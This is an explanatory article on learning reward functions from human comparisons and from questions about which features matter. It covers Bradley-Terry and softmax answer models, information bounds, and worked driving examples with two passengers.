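# Asking people which features matter when learning a reward function

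## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what a comparison leaves out

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics that aims to work out what a person wants a machine to do, using evidence such as the person's behaviour or answers to questions. The result is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviours the person wants more. A robot or software agent can then search for the behaviour that scores highest.

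Reward functions are often learned from comparisons. A person watches pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that fits the picks. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) proposed also asking, after each pick, which feature of the two behaviours accounts for it, such as speed or distance to other cars. The extra question is meant to supply information that the pick alone leaves out.

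### Why not write the reward down?

Many engineers write reward functions by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight self-driving publications whose researchers explained how they chose their reward. The process was roughly the same in all eight. The researchers wrote a simple scoring formula, trained the car on it, looked at the driving, and adjusted the formula by hand until they were satisfied with the driving.

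A reward tuned this way fits the situations its designer had in mind and can fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot while thinking only of terrain without lava. On that terrain, the robot behaves the same whether or not the reward penalises lava, so nothing prompts Alice to include the penalty. The paper concludes that a written reward is one piece of evidence about what the designer intended, not the definition of it. Basu and colleagues give a simpler reason to learn the reward, which is that a car's user should decide how it drives but did not write the formula.

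A natural alternative is for the person to demonstrate the task and the learner to infer a reward that explains the demonstration. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they can be hard to give. To demonstrate with a robot arm, a person has to coordinate all its joints at once. People's habits also differ from what they want. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites evidence that people act consistently cautiously or consistently recklessly in risky situations, even when this serves them badly. And some people do not know what they want until they see it. In earlier work on driving, Basu and colleagues found that people expect to like a self-driving car that drives as they do, but prefer a more defensive one. A learner that copied their driving would therefore get the reward wrong, and more demonstrations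 would not correct the error.

Demonstrations can also leave it unclear which features matter to a person. If someone's demonstrations show no consistent pattern in how close the robot comes to bystanders, the person may not care about that distance, or may care but have been too busy with the rest of the task to control it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

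Comparisons avoid much of this. The person only has to watch and choose, and can choose well between two manoeuvres they could not perform. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same format, with people comparing a language model's responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes pairwise comparison as a primary way modern AI systems learn human preferences. But each comparison provides little information. It yields one verdict on two whole behaviours, whereas a demonstration, as Bıyık notes, pairs an action with every moment of the task.

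### Features, weights and the score

A trajectory, written $\xi$, is one complete behaviour from start to end. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that the reward may depend on. Basu and colleagues used seven features for driving: the car's position relative to the lane centre, its position relative to the road's edge, its alignment with the road, its distance to other cars, its speed, whether it keeps to the right lane, and whether it reverses.

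The usual assumption is that the reward is linear in the features. At a single moment it is $r = \theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the feature values at that moment and $\theta$ lists the weights, one per feature. Adding up over the trajectory gives

$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_F \Phi_F(\xi),$$

where $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory and $F$ is the number of features. A weight expresses how much its feature counts, and in which direction: a positive weight on speed means the person wants more of it, a negative one means less, and zero means indifference. The learner can compute the features of any trajectory. Only the weights are unknown, so learning the reward comes down to estimating a handful of numbers.

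This is a strong simplification, but it is still in use, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on it. It depends on someone having supplied the right list of features. It also limits which preferences the reward can represent, because a linear score rises or falls steadily with each feature and so favours extremes. Bıyık's thesis gives an example from a variant of mini-golf in which users ranked eight targets. The robot could hit the ball anywhere in a wide region, but the best shot under a linear reward always landed near one of the region's corners, so the reward could not represent the preferences of someone whose favourite target lay in the middle.

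### From an answer to a belief

People make mistakes when they compare, so the learner needs an answer model: an assumed probability for each answer, given the person's true weights and the question. The standard one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In reward learning it takes the form

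$$P(\text{“A”} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If A and B score the same, the person picks either with probability one half, and the larger A's advantage, the more likely the person is to pick A. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the answers follow the true reward. If A is better by 1.0, the person picks at random when $\beta = 0$, picks A about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, and picks A over 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the error rate approaches zero. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

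*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for this curve. The formula follows if we assume only that the person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward, and treat them as otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

The formula contains $\beta$ and the score difference only as a product, so the model can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones. Learners usually fix the scale. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), for example, restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1 and treats $\beta$ as a separate setting. Xing argues that the ambiguity is a real problem when attention varies from question to question. An even split of answers may mean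 that two options are equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice, and the standard model treats both as a small difference.

The learner keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability distribution over possible weights, and revises it after every answer by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta, q).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $b'$ the new belief. For each candidate set of weights, the learner multiplies the old probability by the probability that a person with those weights would give this answer. It then rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the probability of candidates that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of those that made it unlikely.

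In Jeon and colleagues' geometric description, a comparison answered without error divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and eliminates everything on one side. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug to reach a goal. Choosing the path around the rug eliminates every reward under which walking on the rug is good. The choice gives no information about how much the person values reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

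### Two people, one answer

Features on which the options agree drop out of a comparison, then. Features on which they differ together cause a less obvious problem.

A driving reward might have three features: speed, clearance (the distance the car keeps from obstacles and people) and lane position. Option A scores one unit higher than option B on both speed and clearance, and the two are equal on lane position. One passenger has weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and cares mostly about speed, while another has weights (0.1, 0.9, 0) and cares mostly about clearance. A's advantage is 1.0 for both passengers (0.9 + 0.1 for the first, 0.1 + 0.9 for the second), so they prefer A equally strongly, and the answer model gives them the same probability of choosing it.

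A third candidate is a passenger who cares only about lane position, and the learner starts with all three candidates equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the learner's belief changes as follows if the person answers "A" every time.

| Candidate weights (speed, clearance, lane) | Advantage of A | Probability of "A" | Belief at the start | After one "A" | After ten "A"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
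| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The comparison nearly rules out the third candidate, but it doesn't help distinguish between the first two, and neither does repeating it. Any weights for speed and clearance that add up to 1 would fit the answers equally well.

The difference matters when the car has to trade one feature against the other. Suppose overtaking gains a unit of speed and loses a unit of clearance. The first passenger's reward for overtaking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the second's is −0.8. The belief in the last column gives a learner no basis for choosing whether to overtake.

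The learner could ask for a comparison between overtaking and staying put. The answer would help distinguish the two passengers, though at $\beta = 1$ each would give the answer that fits the other about 31% of the time. To do this, the learner has to find or construct a pair of trajectories in which the features do not change together, and ask another question. If the comparisons come from data already collected, no such pair may exist.

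*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box next to a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A learned reward can fit all these answers perfectly by scoring redness. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, that reward may favour the small one.

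Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Irrelevant features that accompany the preferred option, noisy answers and an incomplete view of the situation all made the learned reward worse. They also found that optimising a wrong reward tends to push the agent into situations that are unlike those in the training data and have a high learned reward but a low true reward.

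### How much an answer can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on all this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The usual measure of what an answer teaches about the weights, which Merker and colleagues also use, is mutual information:

$$I(\theta; a) = H(a) - H(a \mid \theta) \le \log_2(\text{number of possible answers}).$$

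$H(a)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the person gives it, and $H(a \mid \theta)$ is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the learner knew the weights. A two-way comparison has two possible answers, so it yields at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to prove a minimum number of comparisons that any ranking method needs, regardless of how the comparisons are chosen.

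An answer that names one of $F$ features gives at most $\log_2 F$ bits, or about 2.8 bits for seven features. Asking for both a comparison and a feature allows 2 × 7 = 14 possible pairs of answers, so each pair gives at most $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely sets of weights takes 10 bits, which requires at least ten comparisons, but three of the combined questions could in principle be enough.

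In practice an answer gives less information, mainly because of noise. Suppose the learner thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better option, by 1.0 in either case. Without noise, the answer would give a full bit. At $\beta = 5$ it gives about 0.94 bits, and at $\beta = 1$ only about 0.16. Xing shows that when answers are weakly informative, the information shrinks with the square of $\beta$, so halving $\beta$, the person's reliability, roughly quadruples the number of answers required.

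An unpredictable answer need not be informative either. If only the first two passengers are still possible, the learner cannot be sure that the next answer will be "A", but the answer provides zero bits of information because both passengers would answer "A" with the same probability.

### Asking why

Suppose the passenger who chose A also names the feature that mattered most. Speed accounts for 0.9 of A's 1.0 advantage for the first passenger, and clearance accounts for 0.9 of it for the second. If they report this correctly, the first says "speed" and the second says "clearance", so one answer distinguishes two candidates that ten comparisons did not.

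An importance query is a question about which feature or features matter. A rich query is a comparison followed by an importance query about the same two options. Hwang and colleagues pursue the same idea using reasons given in ordinary language, such as "because it avoids collisions".

Asking which feature mattered may not speed up learning in practice, despite the arithmetic. The question takes time and thought, its answers are noisy and need their own answer model, and it should often be judged against asking another well-chosen comparison instead. The answer may also be wrong, because naming speed as the reason for picking A takes some insight into where the preference came from, which people may lack. If the passenger who cares about clearance says "speed", the learner ends up more confident in the wrong weights than if it had never asked.

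## The different questions one can ask about a feature

A learner can ask a passenger which feature accounts for a choice. It can also ask whether a feature matters at all, which of two values of it the passenger prefers, or what weight it should have. Or it can describe two options purely by their feature values and ask which is better. These questions sound similar, but their answers constrain the weights in different ways.

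The two passengers from the driving example are Nora and Tom. Nora's weights on speed, clearance and lane position are (0.9, 0.1, 0), and Tom's are (0.1, 0.9, 0). One unit of speed is 10 km/h and one unit of clearance is one metre. The table gives their answers to each question, assuming neither makes a mistake.

| Form of question | What the person sees | Question | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
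| General relevance | Only a description of the task | Does clearance matter? | Yes | Yes |
| Importance within a pair | Drives A and B, where A is 10 km/h faster and keeps 1 m more clearance | Which feature is most responsible for your preference? | Speed | Clearance |
| Feature preference | Two values of one feature | Is a gap of 1 m or 2 m better? | 2 m | 2 m |
| Setting a few weights | A road where the car could overtake, and a slider for the weight on clearance | Where should the slider be? | Low enough that the car overtakes | High enough that it stays behind |
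| Comparing lists of values | Two lists of numbers and no drive | 60 km/h with a 1 m gap, or 50 km/h with a 2 m gap? | 60 km/h, 1 m | 50 km/h, 2 m |

Nora and Tom give the same answers about general relevance and about the better gap, so the learner can distinguish them only by asking the other three questions, which each require weighing speed against clearance. The relevance question is still useful for ruling out features. Both passengers would say that lane position doesn't matter, so the learner would have one fewer weight to estimate.

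### Does the feature matter at all?

The relevance question came to robotics from text classification. A program that learns to sort documents by topic usually asks a person to label some of them, which is slow because the person has to read each one. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) let the program also ask about its features, which are single words and short phrases. A person may know which of these indicate a topic.

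The first experiment measured how much perfect advice would help. An "oracle" that could see every document's label picked out the most informative words for 42 sorting problems, drawn from newswire stories, newsgroup posts and news broadcasts. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed documents and false alarms. The advice helped most when there was little other data. With seven labelled documents, it raised the average F1 from 0.36 to 0.48 on the newswire topics and from 0.07 to 0.22 on the newsgroups. With 22, the gain was 0.08 on each, and with 1,000, the program did better using every word. These gains are upper limits, since the experimenters chose in hindsight how many words to keep.

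Eight volunteers then judged words one at a time as relevant or "not-relevant/don't know", without having read the documents first. They found over half of the most informative words, and judging a word took about a fifth of the time of labelling a document. In simulations, the words they chose still sped up learning considerably. Some of the mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. For example, "ct" is a strong sign of a company earnings report, but only to someone who recognises it as an abbreviation for cents. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a later system that uses this approach and collects labels on words and documents fast enough for a person to work with it in real time.

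Raghavan and colleagues could mark their volunteers' answers right or wrong because they could work out from the labelled collection which words are informative. When a reward learner queries someone about what they want, it has no such data to check the answers against.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, applied the question to robots that learn a skill from a few demonstrations. For example, a robot learning to pour water into a cup asks, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the teacher says no, the robot can try starting heights far from any it has seen. If the teacher says that height matters at the end of the pour, the robot keeps its next trials close to the demonstrated heights and looks for the point where pouring starts to fail. A robot's features often have no everyday name, and few teachers understand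 "orientation around the y-axis", so Cakmak and Thomaz suggested that the robot move back and forth along that variable while holding everything else still.

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain way, and asked questions before and while doing the tasks themselves. They asked about 40 questions each, and 82% were about features. Another 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

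Of the questions about features, 28% had the form "Does this matter?", 35% asked whether a feature had to have a particular value, 27% asked whether it could have a particular value, and 10% asked what values were possible. In 59% of their feature questions, people also pointed, held things up or acted out the value. For example, one person held up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. On this evidence, people often ask about features, but they mostly ask about particular values.

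In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Simon asked two questions of each type:

| Type of question | Rated smartest | Rated easiest to answer | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I pour cereal like this?" (a label query) | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 3.3 seconds |
| "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" (a demonstration query) | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 24.1 seconds |
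| "Can I pour at different heights?" (a feature query) | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in ease were not statistically significant. Several people misunderstood a feature query and needed to hear it again. Excluding these people, answers took 4.1 seconds on average, close to the time for a label query. Fifteen of the 18 answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, but one said the question about heights had no yes-or-no answer because "it depended".

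Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and ran no learning algorithm, so they could measure how quickly people answered but not whether the answers would have improved the robot's skill. They also used each type of question with only one skill, so people's opinions about pouring soda may have affected their opinions about feature queries. Both of Simon's feature queries concerned particular values, so nobody had to say whether a feature mattered in general.

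*Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2018) tested this and measured how useful the answers were. Thirty people helped a robot sort groceries into four classes (produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks). The robot could measure 84 features, including an object's colour, size and weight, but also its own joint angles and the noise in the room. Ten people ticked the features they thought useful, ten crossed out the useless ones, and ten picked three example objects per class, from which the robot worked out the features they had in common.

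With only 12 training images, a classifier that used the ticked features made significantly fewer errors than one that used all 84 features or one that used features chosen by an automatic method. The automatic method brought no significant improvement because 12 images gave it too little evidence, but with 100 images it did as well as the people's choices. Ticking useful features worked better than crossing out useless ones with both 12 and 100 images. With 12 images it also worked better than picking examples, which surprised Bullard and colleagues, who had expected people to be better at choosing examples than at listing features. The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat each training run as a separate observation, so ten people who ticked features count as 100 data points.

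The quality of the advice also depended on whether people understood the features listed. Bullard and colleagues asked another 48 people to tick useful features for three more tasks and compared the majority's choices with sets that earlier research had validated. The two agreed closely for playing Pacman and for steering a robot through a crowd, but not for telling fire from smoke in thermal images, where the useful features included the skewness and entropy of pixel intensities.

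### Why "how important is it?" needs a range

A feature with zero weight makes no difference to the score however much it varies, so "it doesn't matter at all" has a clear meaning. "It matters a lot" does not. Under a linear reward, moving feature $i$ across a range of width $\Delta_i$ changes the score by

$$|\theta_i|\,\Delta_i,$$

so how much the feature matters depends on the range as well as the weight. The weight alone won't serve as a measure of importance, because it depends on the unit. If the learner measures clearance in centimetres instead of metres, the weight becomes a hundred times smaller and the passenger's wishes stay the same.

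Suppose someone asks Nora whether speed or clearance matters more to her. If she imagines drives that differ by 10 km/h in speed and one metre in clearance, speed can change her score by 0.9 and clearance by 0.1, so she says "speed". If she imagines a congested street, where drives differ by at most 1 km/h in speed but by two metres in clearance, speed can change her score by 0.09 and clearance by 0.2, so she says "clearance". Both answers are true, and her weights are the same in both cases. A learner that doesn't know which drives she imagined can't draw a conclusion about her weights from either answer.

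A word's relevance also depends on what the person is trying to tell apart, as Raghavan and colleagues' hurricane example shows. "Storm" helps to separate stories about a hurricane from other news. It helps much less to separate stories about Hurricane Mitch from stories about Hurricane George, because it is common in both. The hurricanes' names do separate them, since "Mitch" appears in 42% of the stories about Mitch and in none of those about George.

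Asking about importance within a pair removes the ambiguity, because the pair supplies the range. In the question that Basu and colleagues ask, the range of each feature is the difference between the two trajectories,

$$\Delta_i = |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|,$$

which the learner can compute. Their answer model accordingly multiplies each feature's weight by this difference.

The learner has to use those differences when it interprets the answer. When A and B differ by one unit on both features, answering "speed" means that the weight on speed is larger than the weight on clearance, which is true of Nora but not of Tom. On the congested street, answering "clearance" means only that two units of clearance outweigh a tenth of a unit of speed. The weight on clearance must then be more than a twentieth of the weight on speed, which is true of both Nora and Tom. A learner that took the answer to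 mean "clearance matters most to this person" would be wrong about Nora.

The drawback of this precision is that each answer covers only one pair. The passenger will never name a feature that is the same in A and B, even if she cares about it a lot in other situations. The model also assumes that people consider the differences between A and B, instead of naming the feature they generally think of as important. This assumption needs to be tested empirically.

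### Which value is better?

For a feature preference, the person compares two values of one feature, such as gaps of 1 m and 2 m, and says which is better if everything else stays the same. If the reward is linear, the answer shows the sign of the feature's weight, which a plain "yes, it matters" does not show.

Asking which direction of a feature someone prefers reveals little about the size of its weight. Nora and Tom both want the wider gap, although a metre of clearance is worth nine times as much to Tom. In principle, we could estimate the size from how often each of them mistakenly chooses the narrower gap. If the Bradley-Terry model held for single features with $\beta = 1$, Tom would choose the wider gap about 71% of the time and Nora about 52%, and enough repeated questions would separate them. But people would have to be as unsure about a single feature as the model implies, which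 seems doubtful. Someone who knows that more room is better will probably say so every time, whether it's worth a lot to them or very little.

People also find it hard to imagine that everything else stays the same. A passenger may assume that a wider gap means a slower drive and answer about both at once. The answer covers only two values, so someone who prefers 2 m to 1 m may not prefer 10 m to 5 m, although a linear reward implies that they do.

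Many of the questions that Cakmak and Thomaz's learners asked were also about particular values, but they concerned what a task permits. The answer to "Can I hold it this high?", for example, shows whether a height is acceptable. A feature preference can rank two acceptable values, which is closer to what a reward function needs.

### Setting a few weights and watching the result

The most direct approach is to have people set the weights themselves. Setting them all at once is ordinary reward design, with the problems already described. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead splits the job into a series of small questions that a program chooses.

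One example is an assistant that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward until it picks the right flight from a training list, a nonstop for $7. The assistant has never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she doesn't think to penalise them, and it books one from the next list. We can learn from her finished reward which training flight she considers best, but not how she ranks the flights she would reject.

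To find that out, the program offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would book an overnight flight for $6, the other a daytime flight for $8. She wants neither flight, but she picks the reward that leads to the $8 one. From her choice, the program learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2.

In the version that Mindermann and colleagues call a feature query, Alice sets some of the weights herself. The program selects a small number $K$ of features, leaves their weights free and fixes all the others. Alice adjusts the free weights, perhaps with sliders, and can watch how the behaviour changes. The values of the fixed weights determine which behaviours she can produce this way.

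Mindermann and colleagues wanted people to be able to answer by looking at behaviour, since they thought it hard for anyone to know their "true" weights. The answer model follows from that. If $w$ is the setting Alice chooses and $r^*$ is her true reward, then

$$P(w \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory that results when the machine optimises $w$. She is more likely to choose a setting the better she likes the behaviour it produces. The setting itself needn't match her weights.

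In the overtaking example, suppose the weight on speed is fixed at 1 and the weight on lane position at 0, and the passenger sets the weight on clearance with a slider. Overtaking trades a unit of clearance for a unit of speed, so the car overtakes whenever the slider is below 1. Nora wants it to overtake and is happy with any setting below 1, while Tom is happy with any setting above 1. If Nora leaves the slider at 0.5, the learner should conclude only that she values a unit of clearance less than a unit of speed, not that she values it half as much.

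The program builds each question in steps:

1. Start with no free weights.
2. For each feature in turn, suppose that its weight were free. Search for the fixed weights that would make this question most informative, and record the expected information gain (the mutual information between Alice's answer and her true reward).
3. Free the weight of the feature with the highest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $K$ weights are free, then tune the fixed weights once more and ask the question.

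The search for fixed weights starts from the best of a few random guesses and improves it by gradient descent. To keep the calculation finite, the program considers nine possible settings when one weight is free, five per weight when two are free, and three per weight when three are free. The number of possible answers limits how much information a question can yield, so one slider with nine settings can yield at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, while a comparison can yield at most 1 bit. The slider yields less when many settings lead to the same behaviour. Even the slowest version took a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

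Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on navigating a small grid world with 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward, in 100 new environments. Their questions led to lower regret than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design, even with one free weight per question. Choosing which weight to free brought much of the benefit, and tuning the fixed weights added more. The method also worked when the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features and the questions contained none, but only if the learner allowed for interactions. A learner that assumed a linear reward assigned high probability to a wrong one.

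All the users in these experiments were simulated. They answered according to the same model that the learner assumed, with the same $\beta$, which is about the most favourable test possible. Mindermann and colleagues list a study with real designers as future work. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in the training environment, like the lava in the earlier example, because changing that weight does not change the behaviour that Alice sees.

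### Comparing numbers instead of behaviours

If the learner only needs the features of each option, it can show those without showing the behaviour. The passenger reads two lists (60 km/h with a 1 m gap, 50 km/h with a 2 m gap) and picks one. This is strictly a comparison, not a feature query, but the person sees only the features.

The advantage is that one can choose the pair freely. Real trajectories may include no case in which a large box is blue and a small one red, but a list can combine any values. No machine has to carry out the behaviour either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) uses such lists, called imagined trajectories, where trying things out is slow or dangerous, as in setting lockdown rules for a pandemic or dosing insulin.

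In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, two language models first hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. The models settle on a small set of features, write code to compute each one, and estimate the lowest and highest total it could reach over a whole run. The program then draws values at random from these ranges to form many candidate pairs of lists, and presents the pair on which the reward functions still under consideration disagree most. The two lists in a pair differ in at most two features. The researchers expect this to make the choice easier, but they haven't tested it.

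The estimated ranges cause a different problem here. Someone who reads both numbers knows exactly how far apart the options are, so the question is clear, but the ranges determine which trade-offs the program presents. A feature that lies between 0 and 1 at each step gets a range of 0 to 192 over the 192 steps of a pandemic run, and the program draws uniformly from that range even if real runs stay near the bottom. Many of the resulting lists may therefore describe things that couldn't happen.

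Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method by ranking 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one, then measuring the correlation between the rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones). After 2,000 noisy simulated answers, the correlation was 0.73 and 0.94 for two pandemic rewards, and 0.74 and 0.71 for two insulin rewards. When the program skipped the conversation and used the simulator's raw variables as features, the insulin figures fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Most of the simulator's many variables are irrelevant to the goal, and the program wasted questions on them. Learning from imagined trajectories took no more answers than learning from real ones, and often fewer.

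The simulated test has a flaw that may make the method look better than it is. The true reward scores real trajectories and can't score lists directly, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a stand-in that could, using the same 500 trajectories on which they later scored the result. A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model answer the questions from a written description of the goals. For one insulin reward, the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. For one of the traffic rewards, writing the reward directly worked better.

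No people answered questions in either experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that may be physically impossible, and propose a study with experts in each field to find out.

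## How an answer about importance changes the estimated reward

To learn from the answer "speed", the learner needs an answer model for importance queries. Basu and colleagues start from the fact that, under a linear reward, A's advantage over B is a sum with one term per feature:

$$R(A) - R(B) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\big(\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)\big).$$

Each term is a feature's contribution to the preference. When drive A is one unit faster than B and keeps one unit more clearance, speed contributes 0.9 for Nora and clearance contributes 0.1. In the model, people try to name the feature with the largest contribution, measured as the feature's weight times the absolute difference $\Delta_f$ between the drives. Because the difference is absolute, it doesn't matter which drive is labelled A.

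People will sometimes name the wrong feature. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, handles these errors with a rule based on the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that the relative odds of choosing two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If $U_f$ measures how good option $f$ is, then

$$P(\text{answer} = f) \propto e^{\beta U_f}.$$

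The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options, where $U$ is the reward of each drive. Replacing $U$ with a feature's contribution gives the model for importance queries:

$$P(f \mid \theta, q) = \frac{e^{\beta^f \theta_f \Delta_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta^f \theta_i \Delta_i}}.$$

This function is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The coefficient $\beta^f$ is separate from the coefficient for comparisons, $\beta^c$, because someone may be good at choosing between two drives but bad at explaining the choice.

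### What "speed" teaches about Nora and Tom

Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta^f$ to be 3.8 from a pilot, but they set it to 2.5 in their simulations with noisy users. The calculation below for Nora and Tom also uses 2.5.

| | Speed | Clearance | Lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's contributions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exponential of 2.5 × contribution | 9.49 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Probability that Nora names it | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
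| Probability that Tom names it | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

If the learner starts out thinking that Nora and Tom are equally likely, the answer "speed" raises its belief in Nora to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.11) = 0.88. A second answer of "speed" about a similar pair raises it to 0.98, while an answer of "clearance" instead would bring it back to 0.5. The importance query is expected to give about 0.43 bits of information, and the comparison is expected to give none.

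A rich query uses both answers. If $c$ is the drive that the person chooses and $f$ the feature they name, the model multiplies the two probabilities:

$$P(c, f \mid \theta, q) = P(c \mid \theta, q)\; P(f \mid \theta, q).$$

The next table again includes the candidate who cares only about lane position. The learner starts by treating all three candidates as equally likely and uses $\beta^c = 1$ for the comparison.

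| Candidate | Probability of "A" | Probability of "speed" | Belief after "A" alone | Belief after "A" and "speed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Tom (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Lane position only (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

After both answers, the lane-position candidate is twice as probable as Tom, although the comparison alone favoured Tom. Someone who fits the lane-position candidate cares about neither difference, so the model has them name a feature at random. They say "speed" a third of the time, three times as often as Tom does.

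Lane position gets 8% even though the two drives are identical in it, because the softmax turns a difference of zero into $e^0 = 1$, which still gives the feature some probability. This matters more when the list of features is long. With seven features, five of which don't differ between the drives, Nora says "speed" only 60% of the time and the expected information falls to 0.32 bits, even though Nora and the drives haven't changed. An easy remedy would be to offer people only the features that differ.

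### Features that people dislike

All the weights so far have been zero or positive. Suppose a passenger dislikes speed and has a weight of −0.9 on it, with 0.1 on clearance, the only other feature. The drives differ by one unit on each. Speed decides her choice, so we would expect her to name it. But the formula above, which Basu and colleagues give for their answer model, multiplies the difference by the signed weight. The exponent for speed is then −2.25, and the probability that she names it is only 0.08. If we use the absolute value of the product, $|\theta_f \Delta_f|$, the probability is 0.88.

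The signed version also depends on an arbitrary choice by the engineer. If the car measured slowness instead of speed, the same passenger would have a weight of +0.9, and the signed formula would give 0.88 too.

A learner that uses the signed formula can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct answer. Suppose it considers two passengers equally likely, this one, who strongly dislikes speed, and one who barely minds it, with weights (−0.1, 0.1). The passenger who strongly dislikes speed answers "speed". With the signed formula, the probability the learner assigns to her falls from 0.5 to 0.17, so it concludes that speed probably matters little. With the absolute value, the probability rises to 0.64.

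Basu and colleagues probably intended the absolute value. They describe the person as naming the feature that best accounts for the difference in reward, which could be one the person strongly dislikes or one they strongly like. When they fit $\beta^f$ to real answers, their formula takes the absolute value of the whole product. Basu's dissertation repeats both versions, and neither work specifies which one the learner used in the experiments. The versions agree if every feature is defined so that more of it is better, and several of the driving features are. But the road-edge feature increases as the car gets closer to the edge, so its weight is negative for a passenger who wants to stay away from the edge.

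With the absolute value, an importance answer doesn't reveal whether the passenger likes or dislikes the feature. A passenger with weights (0.9, 0.1) and one with weights (−0.9, 0.1) are equally likely to say "speed". Their choice between the drives can distinguish them, because the passenger who likes speed prefers the faster drive A by 1.0 and the one who dislikes it prefers B by 0.8. It is therefore useful to ask both questions about the same pair, since the choice mostly shows the signs of the weights and the named feature shows which weights are large. The calculations below use the absolute value.

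### When the reason doesn't fit the choice

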